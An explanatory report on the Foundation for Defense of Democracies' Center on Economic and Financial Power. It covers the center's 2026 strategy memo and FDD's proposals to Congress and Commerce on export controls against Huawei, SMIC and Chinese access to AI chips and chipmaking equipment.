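# FDD's Center on Economic and Financial Power on Sanctions and China's AI Chips

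## What is the Center on Economic and Financial Power, and who at FDD works on chips?

The Center on Economic and Financial Power (CEFP) is part of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank in Washington, D.C. The center's staff study how the United States can use sanctions, export controls, tariffs and other economic tools against rival states, chiefly China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. FDD also publishes often on artificial intelligence (AI) chips and on Huawei and SMIC, the two Chinese companies most important to China's domestic supply of them. Most of that chip work comes from FDD's China Program rather than CEFP.

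FDD was founded in 2001 and calls itself a nonpartisan research institute. Journalists often call it hawkish, and some writers on American foreign policy class it as neoconservative. The Atlantic wrote in 2019 that no other institution specialized so much in recommending hard-line policies on Iran. The political scientist John Mearsheimer described FDD in 2007 as part of the Israel lobby. In a recent brief, the center warned that President Trump risked breaking US law by easing sanctions on Russia.

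The center's chairman, Juan Zarate, said FDD takes no funding from foreign governments at a May 2026 event transcribed in FDD's *A Gameplan for American Economic Security* (2026). In 2018, the Associated Press reported that money from the United Arab Emirates had reached FDD through the businessman Elliott Broidy to pay for a conference. FDD replied that it had asked Broidy about ties to foreign governments and that he had denied having any.

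### The center's history and staff

On January 9, 2019, FDD (2019) announced that the Center on Economic and Financial Power would replace and expand its Center on Sanctions and Illicit Finance. Isolating hostile regimes from the financial system remained a core subject, but the new center would also follow changes in trade, finance and technology and how allies and rivals were adapting to them. Mark Dubowitz, FDD's chief executive, said at the time that America and its allies were "ill-prepared" for their opponents' economic warfare. The center's first head was Eric Lorber, a former Treasury adviser who had also advised the sanctions center.

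When FDD (2022) appointed a new head of the center, it dated the launch to 2014 rather than 2019, apparently counting the earlier sanctions center as the same body. *A Gameplan for American Economic Security* (Dezenski and Birenbaum, 2026), the center's main strategy memo, also uses the 2014 date. It traces its argument to a monograph that Lorber wrote in 2017, when the center still had its old name. Lorber argued that Washington had no unified strategy for its economic power and combined sanctions poorly with its other tools.

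Elaine Dezenski has run the center since 2022. She previously worked at the Department of Homeland Security, Interpol and the World Economic Forum, and she focuses on supply chains and corruption. Her deputy, Max Meizlish, worked at the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that administers sanctions. His FDD biography lists sanctions policy, payment systems and blockchain-based finance as his fields. Zarate, who co-founded the center with Dubowitz, chairs its board of advisors. FDD credits him with leading the growth of the US sanctions and anti-money-laundering regime after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when he was a senior Treasury official. Josh Birenbaum, co-author of the 2026 memo, was deputy director when it came out in May but no longer appears on the staff list.

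The center's team has deep experience of sanctions and illicit finance, and its program reflects that. The center's page, FDD's *Center on Economic and Financial Power*, lists export controls as one of many tools, alongside investment screening, tariffs and foreign aid. Its stated lines of work include supply chains but not semiconductors.

### Who writes FDD's chip work

Jack Burnham, a senior research analyst in the China Program, is FDD's regular author on AI chips. He has written about China's semiconductor industry and American supply chains (Burnham, 2024) and about Chinese military suppliers' access to American computing power (Burnham, 2026). With Kershner, an FDD intern, he opposed giving China relief from chip restrictions (Burnham and Kershner, 2025). The China Program's senior director is Craig Singleton, a former US diplomat, and its chairman is Matt Pottinger, deputy national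 security adviser in the first Trump administration.

FDD Action, a separate advocacy organization that FDD executives formed in 2019, produces work aimed directly at lawmakers. It registered to lobby that November. In April 2026, FDD Action (2026) published a readout of a briefing on export controls ahead of a House committee's work on several bills. The speakers were Singleton and Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at another think tank, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). FDD's people also write about chips for other publishers. For example, the Hinrich Foundation published a paper by Picarsic and Emily de La Bruyère, an FDD senior fellow, on how China secured its chip supply.

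The center's own staff appear to have written very little on Huawei, SMIC or AI chips. The clearest exception is *Adversary Supply Chains Targeted in Major Update to U.S. Export Controls*, an FDD policy brief of October 1, 2025, by Burnham and Susan Soh, a research associate at the center. The brief is mainly about how export controls treat subsidiaries, with AI chips as an example. Burnham and Soh argue that China's military has kept partial access to American chips through shell companies that no US list names. At the May 2026 launch, Dezenski accused Beijing of exploiting monopolies in several sectors, including semiconductors, rare earths, batteries and pharmaceuticals.

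FDD said in 2022 that the center works closely with its China Program. But a recommendation about Huawei published under Burnham's name alone shows what an analyst in the China Program thinks, and is weaker evidence of the center's view.

### Sanctions, export controls and the Entity List

Through sanctions, Treasury can freeze a target's assets and forbid Americans to pay it, lend to it or trade with it. Treasury can also threaten secondary sanctions, which penalize third parties, such as foreign banks, that keep doing business with the target. Faced with that threat, a bank that needs dollars will usually drop the target as a customer.

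Export controls restrict the movement of goods, software and technical know-how. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which items need a government license, and for which countries, buyers and uses. A foreign company subject only to export controls can still hold a bank account and sell its products, but it loses free access to certain American technology.

The main tool against individual companies is the Entity List, on which BIS puts foreign organizations it judges to be acting against US security or foreign policy interests. Suppliers then need a license to send them controlled items, and BIS has granted many. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. Huawei was on the list for that whole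 period, and BIS added SMIC in December 2020. The licensing policy for SMIC was strict only for the most advanced production.

The list also covered only the companies it named. In November 2020 Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a consortium backed by the Chinese government and reportedly transferred some research teams and technology with it. BIS never listed Honor, which resumed buying from American suppliers. Treasury has long dealt with this problem through its "50 percent rule", which automatically extends sanctions on a company to any firm in which it owns half or more. Commerce adopted a matching rule for the Entity List at the end of September 2025, a change Burnham and Soh welcomed. One sentence of their brief reverses the ownership, as if the Treasury rule covered a sanctioned company's owners. BIS suspended the Commerce rule from November 10, 2025 through November 9, 2026, according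 to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Department of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule* (2025).

Another instrument, the foreign direct product rule, extends US controls to products that foreign companies make abroad using American technology, software or equipment. For example, a Taiwanese factory that relies on American machines, as nearly every advanced chip factory does, may need a US license to ship a chip to a Chinese customer.

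### From design to finished AI chip

Engineers design an AI chip's circuits with specialized software, and Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens lead the market for it. Chip designers usually own no factories, so they send the finished files to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Nvidia, the leading American designer, relies on TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan. In China, Huawei designs its Ascend AI chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon, and SMIC, which China Leadership Monitor describes as the country's largest foundry, makes them.

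TSMC, rather than SMIC, made Huawei's first Ascend 910 in 2019, as the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank critical of the controls, notes in ITIF (2025). Huawei later got more Ascend chips from TSMC by ordering through other design firms, according to the Congressional Research Service. FDD (2026) cited reports that another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, might take over some of SMIC's AI chip work for Huawei.

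The foundry builds the circuits on discs of silicon, layer by layer. Lithography machines project each layer's pattern onto the disc with light, and other machines deposit material, etch it away and inspect the result. The industry labels each generation of this process in nanometers. Newer generations have smaller numbers and fit more transistors into the same area, but the number no longer measures any particular part of the chip.

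The most advanced lithography uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines. China cannot buy them, but it has many of the previous generation, which use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). A single DUV exposure is too coarse for a modern AI chip, so SMIC splits a fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn over the same spot. This technique, called multi-patterning, is slower and leaves more room for error, but it works, and TSMC used it for its early 7-nanometer chips.

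The same DUV machine can make a 28-nanometer chip for a car or a 7-nanometer chip for an AI data center, which makes it hard to control. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, says the Dutch government allows exports of some models to certain Chinese firms for older-generation production, and that buyers then stockpile them or divert them to advanced lines. It also argues that all of China's advanced AI chip production depends on this equipment. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) makes a similar case and identifies SMIC as the leading buyer and Huawei as SMIC's main customer.

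A fast processor also needs fast memory, because training an AI model moves enormous amounts of data in and out of the chip, and the processor sits idle while it waits for data. High-bandwidth memory solves this by stacking memory chips in layers, with thousands of vertical connections, and placing the stack right beside the processor. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the gain in speed at more than 130-fold, from 25 gigabytes per second for conventional memory to 3.35 terabytes per second. Only three companies made high-bandwidth memory at scale in 2023. SK Hynix and Samsung, both in South Korea, together held 91 percent of the market, and the third was Micron in the United States.

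### US controls on Huawei and SMIC, 2019–2024

Export controls on Huawei began as a sanctions matter in May 2019, when BIS put the company on the Entity List, citing alleged violations of US sanctions on Iran. AI chips were not yet the main concern. *Backfire*, another ITIF report (Balbontin 2025), calls the controls an attempt to kill Huawei for doing business with Iran and distinguishes them from Washington's earlier campaign against its telecom equipment on cybersecurity grounds.

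The listing left a large gap because Huawei could still have its chips made abroad. In May 2020 BIS closed that gap by extending the foreign direct product rule to any company that used American technology to make chips for Huawei. TSMC depended on American equipment, so it had to stop. Huawei no longer had a leading foundry to make its designs, and SMIC was the obvious Chinese substitute. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December over its alleged ties to China's military.

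Before October 7, 2022, Washington had mostly targeted named companies. That day, the Biden administration imposed controls on China as a whole, restricting sales of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making processors at 14 or 16 nanometers or below. The aim also changed from punishing particular firms to holding back China's AI industry.

Less than a year later, on August 29, 2023, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometer processor that SMIC had made on DUV machines. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* treats the launch as Huawei's return to the 5G phone business, from which the controls had effectively shut it out. The launch also showed that SMIC could make chips well beyond the limit BIS had set. That October BIS tightened its rules on chips and equipment, extending them to the slightly slower versions of Nvidia's chips that the company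 had been selling in China. By then the Netherlands had agreed to restrict exports of its most advanced DUV machines.

The last big package of export controls in the period came on December 2, 2024. The research firm Rhodium Group, in *Slaying Self-Reliance*, saw Huawei and SMIC together as its main focus. BIS also restricted exports of advanced high-bandwidth memory to all of China for the first time. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* notes that Chinese firms had kept buying this memory in huge volumes because earlier rules concentrated on processors. Huawei's best AI chips still used memory from Samsung.

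The package also applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment, with the tightest terms for 16 Chinese entities, and added 140 names to the Entity List. Several of the additions were chip factories that analysts had linked to Huawei but that had operated with few or no restrictions. Another provision required exporters to check for physical links between factories before shipping. It addressed a problem at SMIC, where an advanced factory that could not receive certain American equipment stood next to an older-generation one that could. An automated overhead track carried wafers between the two, so in practice they were a single plant.

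## How does the center think sanctions and export controls should be used?

The center answers this question most fully in *A Gameplan for American Economic Security*, a strategy memo that Dezenski and Birenbaum published in May 2026. They argue that the United States has more economic power than any rival but uses only a fraction of it, usually one tool at a time. They want a single body to plan sanctions, export controls, tariffs and aid together. They also want more staff to enforce the rules and a bloc of allies that applies the same restrictions.

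The memo is mostly about finance and trade. It mentions chips only as "legacy semiconductors", another name for foundational chips, in a list of goods that the United States depends on China for. It does not mention Huawei, SMIC or AI chips, so its implications for them have to be inferred.

### Scattered tools and weak enforcement

Dozens of agencies share America's economic power, and Dezenski and Birenbaum describe the coordination among them as ad hoc. At the launch of their memo, Tom Hill, a senior staffer on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, blamed decades of reorganization for this. In 1979, for example, Washington moved commercial diplomacy from the State Department to Commerce, a mainly domestic agency, where its budget has shrunk ever since.

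In the memo, Dezenski and Birenbaum also argue that Washington has mostly used these tools to express disapproval or to look active to voters. They cite the "poorly enforced" export controls aimed at China's civil-military fusion, Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. FDD's *Gears of National Economic Power*, an interactive guide to the memo, repeats the criticism for export controls in general. That criticism is too sweeping for chip controls. In *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, Kilcrease (2026) reviewed 20 American pressure campaigns for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. She concluded that the controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment had arguably worked when judged by narrow, short-term measures, though she doubted they would last.

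Dezenski and Birenbaum also complain that the Treasury's sanctions work is understaffed. They estimate that OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, has 200 to 300 employees, while more than 18,000 people, organizations and jurisdictions are under US sanctions. That is 60 to 90 targets per employee. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, receives 3 million to 5 million of them a year and cannot analyze them all. At the launch, Meizlish said, as a rough comparison, that Treasury had spent about $3.4 billion in ten years on its sanctions and illicit-finance offices, while two months of war with Iran had cost $25 billion.

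The authors admit that asking for more enforcement is hardly original, but they call it their most vital recommendation. They also list customs inspectors and foreign bribery prosecutors as understaffed, but not BIS, which would have to catch smuggled chips.

### The Economic Pentagon

To remedy scattered authority, Dezenski and Birenbaum propose an "Economic Pentagon", a command center for economic policy toward rivals. They leave its final form open and do not insist on a new agency. As a first step, the president could give the existing National Economic Council a security mandate or create an Economic Security Council beside the National Security Council. A permanent body could later take over the tools, or it could handle analysis and planning and leave operational decisions to the agencies.

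Dezenski gave the most detailed version in *Economic Statecraft and Advancing U.S. Interests Abroad*, her testimony to a House subcommittee on May 14, 2025. She proposed an Interagency Economic Command Center modeled on the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the council of America's senior military officers. A deputy national security adviser and a new deputy secretary of state would chair it. BIS, OFAC, FinCEN and the committee that reviews foreign investment would have seats.

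A permanent planning staff would run war games on scenarios such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and keep packages of economic measures ready for use. It could also recommend acting early. The memo suggests sanctioning Russian oil tankers while they are still under construction if they seem bound for the "shadow fleet" that carries sanctioned oil. The same approach to chips might mean restricting a Chinese factory's suppliers before the factory opens, although the memo does not propose this.

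Dezenski and Birenbaum acknowledge that reorganization has limits. Dezenski helped set up the Department of Homeland Security after 2001, and the memo presents that merger partly as a warning. Congress has not taken up the idea. Hill said that conversations on Capitol Hill were "not yet about an Economic Pentagon", though he saw wide agreement that the present arrangement works badly.

### The Near-Global Economy

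The memo's most ambitious proposal is a trading bloc called the Near-Global Economy. Members would get favorable trade terms and easier access to American consumers, finance and investment, and perhaps to sensitive technology. In return, they would follow US sanctions, tariffs, export controls and investment rules against what the memo calls rogue nations. They would also have to enforce rules against money laundering and avoid conduct such as dumping, state-backed crime and repression.

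Dezenski and Birenbaum call this a customs union, but it would have no treaty, charter or staff. They compare it to the G7 rather than the United Nations. A country would belong by following the rules. One that complied only in part would get partial access, with higher tariffs and tighter limits on investment the further it fell short. Governments would judge compliance from public data and the work of journalists and researchers, and would count secrecy against a country.

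The clause on export controls matters most for chips. The United States does not make every machine or component that China needs, so a control works much better when the other suppliers adopt it too. The memo would extend the same duty to countries outside the bloc that receive emergency American aid after a change of government. They would have to follow US-led export controls, share intelligence on illegal transshipment and help prosecute evasion.

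### Tougher penalties and safer supply chains

An appendix lists dozens of further measures. The one most directly about export controls would ban arms exports and control exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It would apply to any country that threatens to change borders by force, threatens offensive use of weapons of mass destruction, helps spread them or funds terrorist groups. The wording covers "de facto" borders as well as legal ones, so the measure could apply to China over Taiwan. Chips would presumably fall under the dual-use controls, but the memo does not say how strict those would be.

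Dezenski and Birenbaum also want many more secondary sanctions, including on lawyers, bankers and brokers who handle sanctioned goods, hide ownership to evade the law or skip basic checks on their customers. They favor using Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act against whole jurisdictions. It lets Treasury declare a foreign country or bank a "primary money laundering concern" and then impose special measures, up to cutting off the accounts through which foreign banks clear dollars. The memo names Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates as possible targets. If a jurisdiction did not improve, they would add sanctions, export controls and tariffs.

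Outbound investment screening would restrict American investment in rivals' industries. Washington already limits some investment in sensitive technology, but the memo calls for a comprehensive system covering the core industries behind a rival's military production. It singles out passive funds, which buy Chinese shares automatically because an index includes them. The proposal does not list the core industries, but chips would almost certainly be one.

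The memo calls moving supply chains from rivals to friendly countries "ally-shoring". This would apply to foundational chips, batteries, medicines and rare earths. The fear is that Beijing could cut off supply, as it did with rare earths for Japan in 2010. Tariffs would come first, to offset the subsidies and other practices that make Chinese goods cheap, followed by investment in allied producers. The timetable is a problem because the memo warns that many supply chains may need more than a decade to diversify, while Dezenski estimated at the launch of Dezenski and Birenbaum's memo that the United States had five to eight years at most.

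Ally-shoring relies on America's buying power, which gives it leverage over the foundational chips China sells. China is a buyer of advanced AI chips, so there America's leverage comes from withholding supply. At the launch, audience member Geoff Irving argued that export controls make less and less sense for a country that imports so much. Birenbaum replied by discussing limits on Chinese-connected cars and did not defend export controls.

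### An illustration: AI servers bought through a front company

The memo contains no chip-smuggling case, so this example is invented. A new trading company in a third country orders servers containing restricted AI chips, pays in dollars through a local bank, and sends the servers on to a data center in China.

The foreign direct product rule applies first. Kilcrease explains that it requires the company to get a US license to send the servers to China, even if they have never been in the United States. Shipping without a license is illegal and gives investigators grounds for a case. But the rule stops the delivery only if the seller or an official learns in time who the real customer is.

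A New York bank that clears the dollar payment might also notice that a company a few weeks old, with no history in electronics, is moving tens of millions of dollars that came from China. US law would then require the bank to send FinCEN a suspicious-activity report. The report would not stop the payment, and it would join millions of others. Dezenski and Birenbaum propose a pilot in which FinCEN would train an AI system on past reports and test whether it could find new patterns or leads. FinCEN has already used such reports to study suspected evasion of the export controls on Russia.

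Secondary sanctions would pressure the local bank, which might drop the trading company rather than risk losing access to dollars. But a Chinese buyer may face export controls without being under Treasury sanctions, which leaves a legal gap. The memo's broader version, which would reach anyone who sets up a company to evade laws or regulations, seems to close that gap. It would also reach the lawyer who registered the front company.

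These measures would not recover servers already running in China, but they could make the next purchase harder, especially if the agencies shared information early. BIS might know about the shipment and FinCEN about the payment, while OFAC would decide on sanctions. The argument for joint planning is persuasive in a case like this, even without the rest of the memo.

### What has changed since 2017

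FDD made this diagnosis in 2017. *Securing American Interests*, a monograph with Lorber as lead author, said in its foreword that the tools were "dispersed across various agencies with little coordination". It also warned that rivals were learning to weaken sanctions through alternative currencies and better evasion. It recommended a national economic security strategy, a policy planning office in the Treasury and an advisory board to improve coordination with business on sanctions. FDD's *Economic Security* page still lists Lorber as a senior adviser to the center.

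The center's proposals have differed on which department should house coordination. The 2017 proposal put the planning office in the Treasury, while in 2025 Dezenski wanted the State Department to be the operational hub. The 2026 memo leaves the choice open. The focus on China has also grown. The 2017 foreword put North Korea's cyberattacks on banks and Iran's conduct in the Middle East first and treated China as a longer-term challenge. The 2026 memo calls China the "economic pacing threat", the rival against which the United States should measure itself.

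The center has become more demanding about front companies. FDD published Dezenski's 2025 warning that hidden ownership lets buyers use these companies to acquire stolen technology. She asked Congress to support full enforcement of the Corporate Transparency Act, a 2021 law that requires companies to disclose their real owners. The memo proposes replacing that law with a total ban on anonymous companies, including in foreign deals with a link to the United States.

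### Does the United States already overuse sanctions?

Many critics think Washington should impose fewer sanctions. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) quoted a 2016 warning by Jacob Lew, then Treasury secretary, that overuse could weaken America's economic leadership and the sanctions themselves. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a more restrained foreign policy, argues that financial sanctions have pushed Russia, China and the European Union to build alternatives beyond American reach. Jacobin's *The United States Has Overused Its Sanctions Weapon* (2025) finds a similar account in *Chokepoints*, a book by the former sanctions official Edward Fishman.

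The US has increased its use of sanctions. The Georgetown Security Studies Review counts 743 new US sanctions designations in 2021 and more than 2,300 in 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The damage to the dollar is harder to establish. Its share of the world's allocated currency reserves fell from about 71 percent in 1999 to about 57 percent in early 2026, according to Foreign Policy in Focus' *America's Sanctions Are Building a Post-Dollar World*. Most of that decline came before 2022, and no other currency is close to replacing the dollar.

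Resistance to secondary sanctions is easier to see. On May 2, 2026, three days before the launch of Dezenski and Birenbaum's memo, China's commerce ministry ordered that certain US sanctions connected with Iranian oil would have no effect in China. China-US Focus describes the order as Beijing's first legal challenge to American secondary sanctions and says foreign companies that comply with the sanctions could be liable in China. A bank with business in both countries could then face a penalty whichever side it obeyed. At the launch, Dezenski took the order as a sign that American pressure was "pinching a nerve".

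In a footnote, Dezenski and Birenbaum respond to the objection that sanctions are overused by arguing that the number of sanctions matters less than their results and drawbacks. They accept that some have failed, and blame unrealistic goals, refusal to negotiate, weak enforcement and too few penalties for those who help targets evade sanctions. This is a fair answer to critics who only count sanctions, but it is less convincing on the harm that successful sanctions can do by giving other countries a reason to avoid the dollar. To address that problem, the memo proposes sanctioning organizations that build payment systems meant to bypass the dollar, which could strengthen the motive for building them.

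The memo cites Kilcrease when it argues that Washington has used only a small part of its economic arsenal. She agrees with the memo about planning and resources, but she finds that American pressure campaigns have reached historic levels and that targets' efforts to adapt will weaken future ones. She wants officials to set limits in advance and decide what would count as failure. The memo calls for guardrails against abuse and for easing penalties when a target changes course, but it has no comparable test for when to abandon a policy that isn't working.

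### Would allies join?

The history of chip controls suggests that allies will accept specific restrictions, often under pressure, but not a permanent obligation to follow Washington. Kilcrease writes that the Netherlands and Japan restricted chipmaking equipment after American diplomacy, backed by the threat that US rules would apply to their companies anyway. Other allies were reluctant, partly because China was a leading trading partner for most of them, and none supported a complete break with it. The October 2022 controls nearly forced Taiwanese- and Korean-owned chip factories in China to close before Washington granted exemptions. Even on Huawei's telecom equipment, years of lobbying produced only a patchwork of restrictions.

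Secondary sanctions could make it harder to recruit allies. Defense Priorities notes that allies resented these sanctions when they blocked European companies from buying Iranian oil. The moderator at the launch, Warren Strobel of the *Washington Post*, asked whether President Trump's tariffs and his dispute with Europe over Greenland had left relations with allies in need of repair. Hill said allies were eager to cooperate on critical minerals, but acknowledged that this might not be true in other sectors. Birenbaum called Europe's approach to China dangerous for the American economy and predicted that commercial interests would outlast the present leaders.

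The bloc would also commit its members to much more than chip controls require. An agreement among a few suppliers, chiefly the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, would cover most of the advanced equipment, memory and manufacturing that China lacks. Those governments could align their export rules without adopting American tariffs and sanctions.

The United States does not yet meet the proposed standard. Dezenski and Birenbaum call it the world's leading financial secrecy jurisdiction and say it must follow the rules it sets for others. But the government has suspended enforcement of the Corporate Transparency Act. When an audience member at the launch asked how the center could make its case while Washington was moving in the opposite direction, Dezenski called the issue "a huge concern" and said that registering her own company had taken ten minutes.

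## What does FDD ask Congress and the Commerce Department to do about Huawei, SMIC and AI chips?

FDD wants Washington to stop selling advanced AI chips to China and to cut off the machines, maintenance and rented computing power that China could use instead. Jack Burnham of the China Program makes most of these recommendations in short policy briefs aimed at Congress and the Commerce Department. FDD Action campaigns for bills that would make many of them law.

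As of December 5, 2026, congressional leaders plan to add three of these bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, which Congress has not yet passed. Commerce has tightened some controls since 2025 and relaxed others. Several groups besides FDD pressed for the same measures, so FDD's own influence is hard to identify.

FDD Action prefers legislation because a president can waive controls that rest only on executive action, or trade them away in talks with Beijing. Craig Singleton of the China Program and Ryan Fedasiuk of AEI made this argument in a briefing for Congress on April 16, 2026, while President Trump was planning a trip to Beijing. FDD Action's *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026) summarizes the briefing.

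### Chipmaking equipment

On April 2, 2026, Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim and Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the MATCH Act. Burnham discussed the bill the next day, without naming it, in FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026). The bill would ban American companies from selling advanced chipmaking tools to foundries in rival countries, or servicing those tools, unless American or allied companies control the foundry. It would also restrict trade with SMIC and two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC.

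Rules that bind only American companies cover just part of the market for chipmaking equipment. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* puts the U.S. share of value added in that equipment at 41 percent, and the shares of Europe and Japan at 24 percent each. Singleton argued that if Dutch and Japanese suppliers sell China what American companies can't, American companies lose sales and China loses little.

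The bill would therefore give allied governments 150 days to show progress toward matching US controls. After that, Commerce could use the foreign direct product rule. The lithography machines that ASML builds in the Netherlands contain parts made with American technology, so Commerce could require a US license before ASML shipped one to China, even if Dutch law allowed the sale. Burnham wanted Washington to cooperate with allies and use unilateral controls only as a last resort. He also wanted it to work with allies on cybersecurity, because Chinese hackers have targeted ASML and Taiwanese chipmakers.

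Speakers at the April 16 briefing put the most weight on servicing. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers imported hundreds of older DUV machines in 2023 and 2024, at roughly $100 million each, and ASML's engineers have to service them constantly. A servicing ban, unlike a sales ban, would affect machines that China already owns. The speakers estimated that it could make Huawei's machines obsolete within a few years. They thought Congress had much less leverage over high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor in a finished AI chip.

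The effect depends on how much servicing continues. FDD's April 3 brief implies that ASML stopped servicing its high-end machines in China in April 2024, but the briefing assumed that China still relied on ASML's engineers.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee has since advanced a version of the bill. In later negotiations, lawmakers softened the ban on servicing, the part that FDD Action valued most. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, ASML and other suppliers could maintain restricted machines in China if Washington approved. The ban's effect would then depend largely on how many licenses BIS granted, which brings back the executive discretion that Singleton and Fedasiuk wanted to limit.

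The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected to the bill, saying allies should settle export controls through consultation, and the Dutch government called it unacceptable overreach, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. China accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's sales, and JPMorgan estimated that the restrictions could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. A senior European official said the White House had described the bill as Congress's own initiative. Burnham said he preferred cooperation, but a 150-day deadline backed by penalties looks more like coercion.

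### The letters about Hua Hong

In April 2026 Commerce sent letters banning three American equipment makers, Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, from supplying certain factories owned by the foundry Hua Hong and its subsidiary Huali. Commerce uses such letters to quickly halt sales to a particular customer. Neither Hua Hong nor Huali was under US trade sanctions at the time.

Hua Hong is China's second-largest foundry, and Reuters had reported in March that it could make 7-nanometer chips. If Hua Hong took over some of Huawei's work from SMIC, restrictions aimed at SMIC would become less effective.

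In FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (April 29, 2026), Burnham supported the letters but did not expect them to stop China from building up its foundries. ASML had serviced equipment already in China, and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier, had sold key inputs to Chinese firms. He asked Commerce to keep targeting American sales and to work with Tokyo and Amsterdam to close the gaps in their rules. Less than four weeks earlier, he had called unilateral controls a last resort. He now wanted Washington to raise in negotiations the possibility of using the foreign direct product rule against foreign suppliers.

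Burnham also wanted the government to restore arrangements for sharing information with companies about Chinese cyber-espionage. Otherwise China might steal designs for equipment it could no longer buy.

### SMIC's chips in government purchases

In the fiscal year 2023 NDAA, Congress banned SMIC, CXMT and YMTC from selling to the federal government because of their alleged ties to Beijing and the Chinese military. The Federal Acquisition Regulatory (FAR) Council, which writes purchasing rules for federal agencies, later proposed restrictions to carry out the law. FDD sent the council an institutional comment in April 2026.

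The comment asks the council to cover commercial products and commercial computing and telecommunications services. An agency that never deals with SMIC may still buy a router or laptop with a SMIC chip inside. Bidders would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether their products contain chips from the three companies, and document that inquiry. They could consult government and supplier websites or use services that trace supply chains.

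FDD would pair this duty with legal protection. For example, a laptop seller that found a YMTC memory chip in another manufacturer's drive could report it without facing civil liability or losing its eligibility for contracts. Companies that reported such chips after winning a contract would get similar protection, as would bidders that made a reasonable inquiry into their own products but missed a banned chip. The protection gives companies a reason to look, but a loose definition of "reasonable" could protect those that barely tried. FDD concedes that the inquiries may not find every banned chip.

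The comment is mostly about foundational chips. FDD cites a Rhodium Group estimate that Chinese firms will probably make nearly 40 percent of them within a decade. American weapons use many such parts, and a single F-35 fighter contains tens of thousands of chips. FDD fears that Beijing could withhold supplies, as it has done with rare earths, or use hidden flaws in the chips to spy on government systems. It bases the spying concern on a warning from US counterintelligence officials that such flaws may exist, and describes no confirmed case.

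FDD argues that government purchases help these companies gain market share while they supply China's military. It also expects CXMT to become a major supplier to Huawei of high-bandwidth memory, which is used in AI chips. A purchasing ban would mainly reduce the companies' income and protect American agencies, and would not stop SMIC from making AI chips. Cost would also limit the ban's reach. FDD asks the council to concentrate on the products most likely to be compromised, which would narrow the broad coverage it requests elsewhere in the comment.

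### Licensed Nvidia sales to China

In July 2025 Burnham and Kershner urged Commerce to enforce its rules more strictly and keep its controls on chip design software and manufacturing equipment. They also wanted Congress to screen American investment in Chinese technology. The next month, Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China, Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell some AI chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, starting with the H20, a model that complied with earlier export limits.

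On December 8, 2025, Trump offered China the H200, which is nearly six times as powerful as the H20, for a 25 percent share. Two days later, in FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), Burnham called this a "pay-to-play scheme." He thought the H20 offer was a strategic mistake and the H200 offer a worse one, because it would immediately help Chinese firms and set a bad precedent for later negotiations. He asked the administration to strengthen BIS's ability to investigate violations, prioritize sales to allies, and use its new Genesis Mission to improve American open-source AI models. Later that month, Burnham (2025) wrote in *The National Interest* that Washington seemed to be giving up its advantage for fear of a trade dispute.

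Commerce went ahead, and from January 15, 2026, BIS considered applications to sell such chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Trump also placed a 25 percent import tariff on the H200 and a comparable AMD chip. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains that the two measures together work as an export fee.

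On January 21, FDD Action warned that selling China three million H200s would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Actual sales appear to have been far smaller. CSIS's *Export Controls* notes that Nvidia had licenses for limited quantities but expected no meaningful shipments in the near term, because the U.S. and Chinese governments both restricted them. On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Chinese companies had bought a small number of H200s, and he did not rule out further sales.

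Burnham replied on July 16 in FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). He argued that even small shipments would relieve pressure on leading Chinese AI companies while China developed its own chips, and that China's military might use the chips directly. He named Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance among the companies that Beijing had reportedly allowed to buy. He asked Congress to supervise chip sales more closely and to strengthen controls on Japanese and Dutch chipmaking equipment that uses American technology. The brief did not estimate how many chips had reached China, so it could not show how much they helped.

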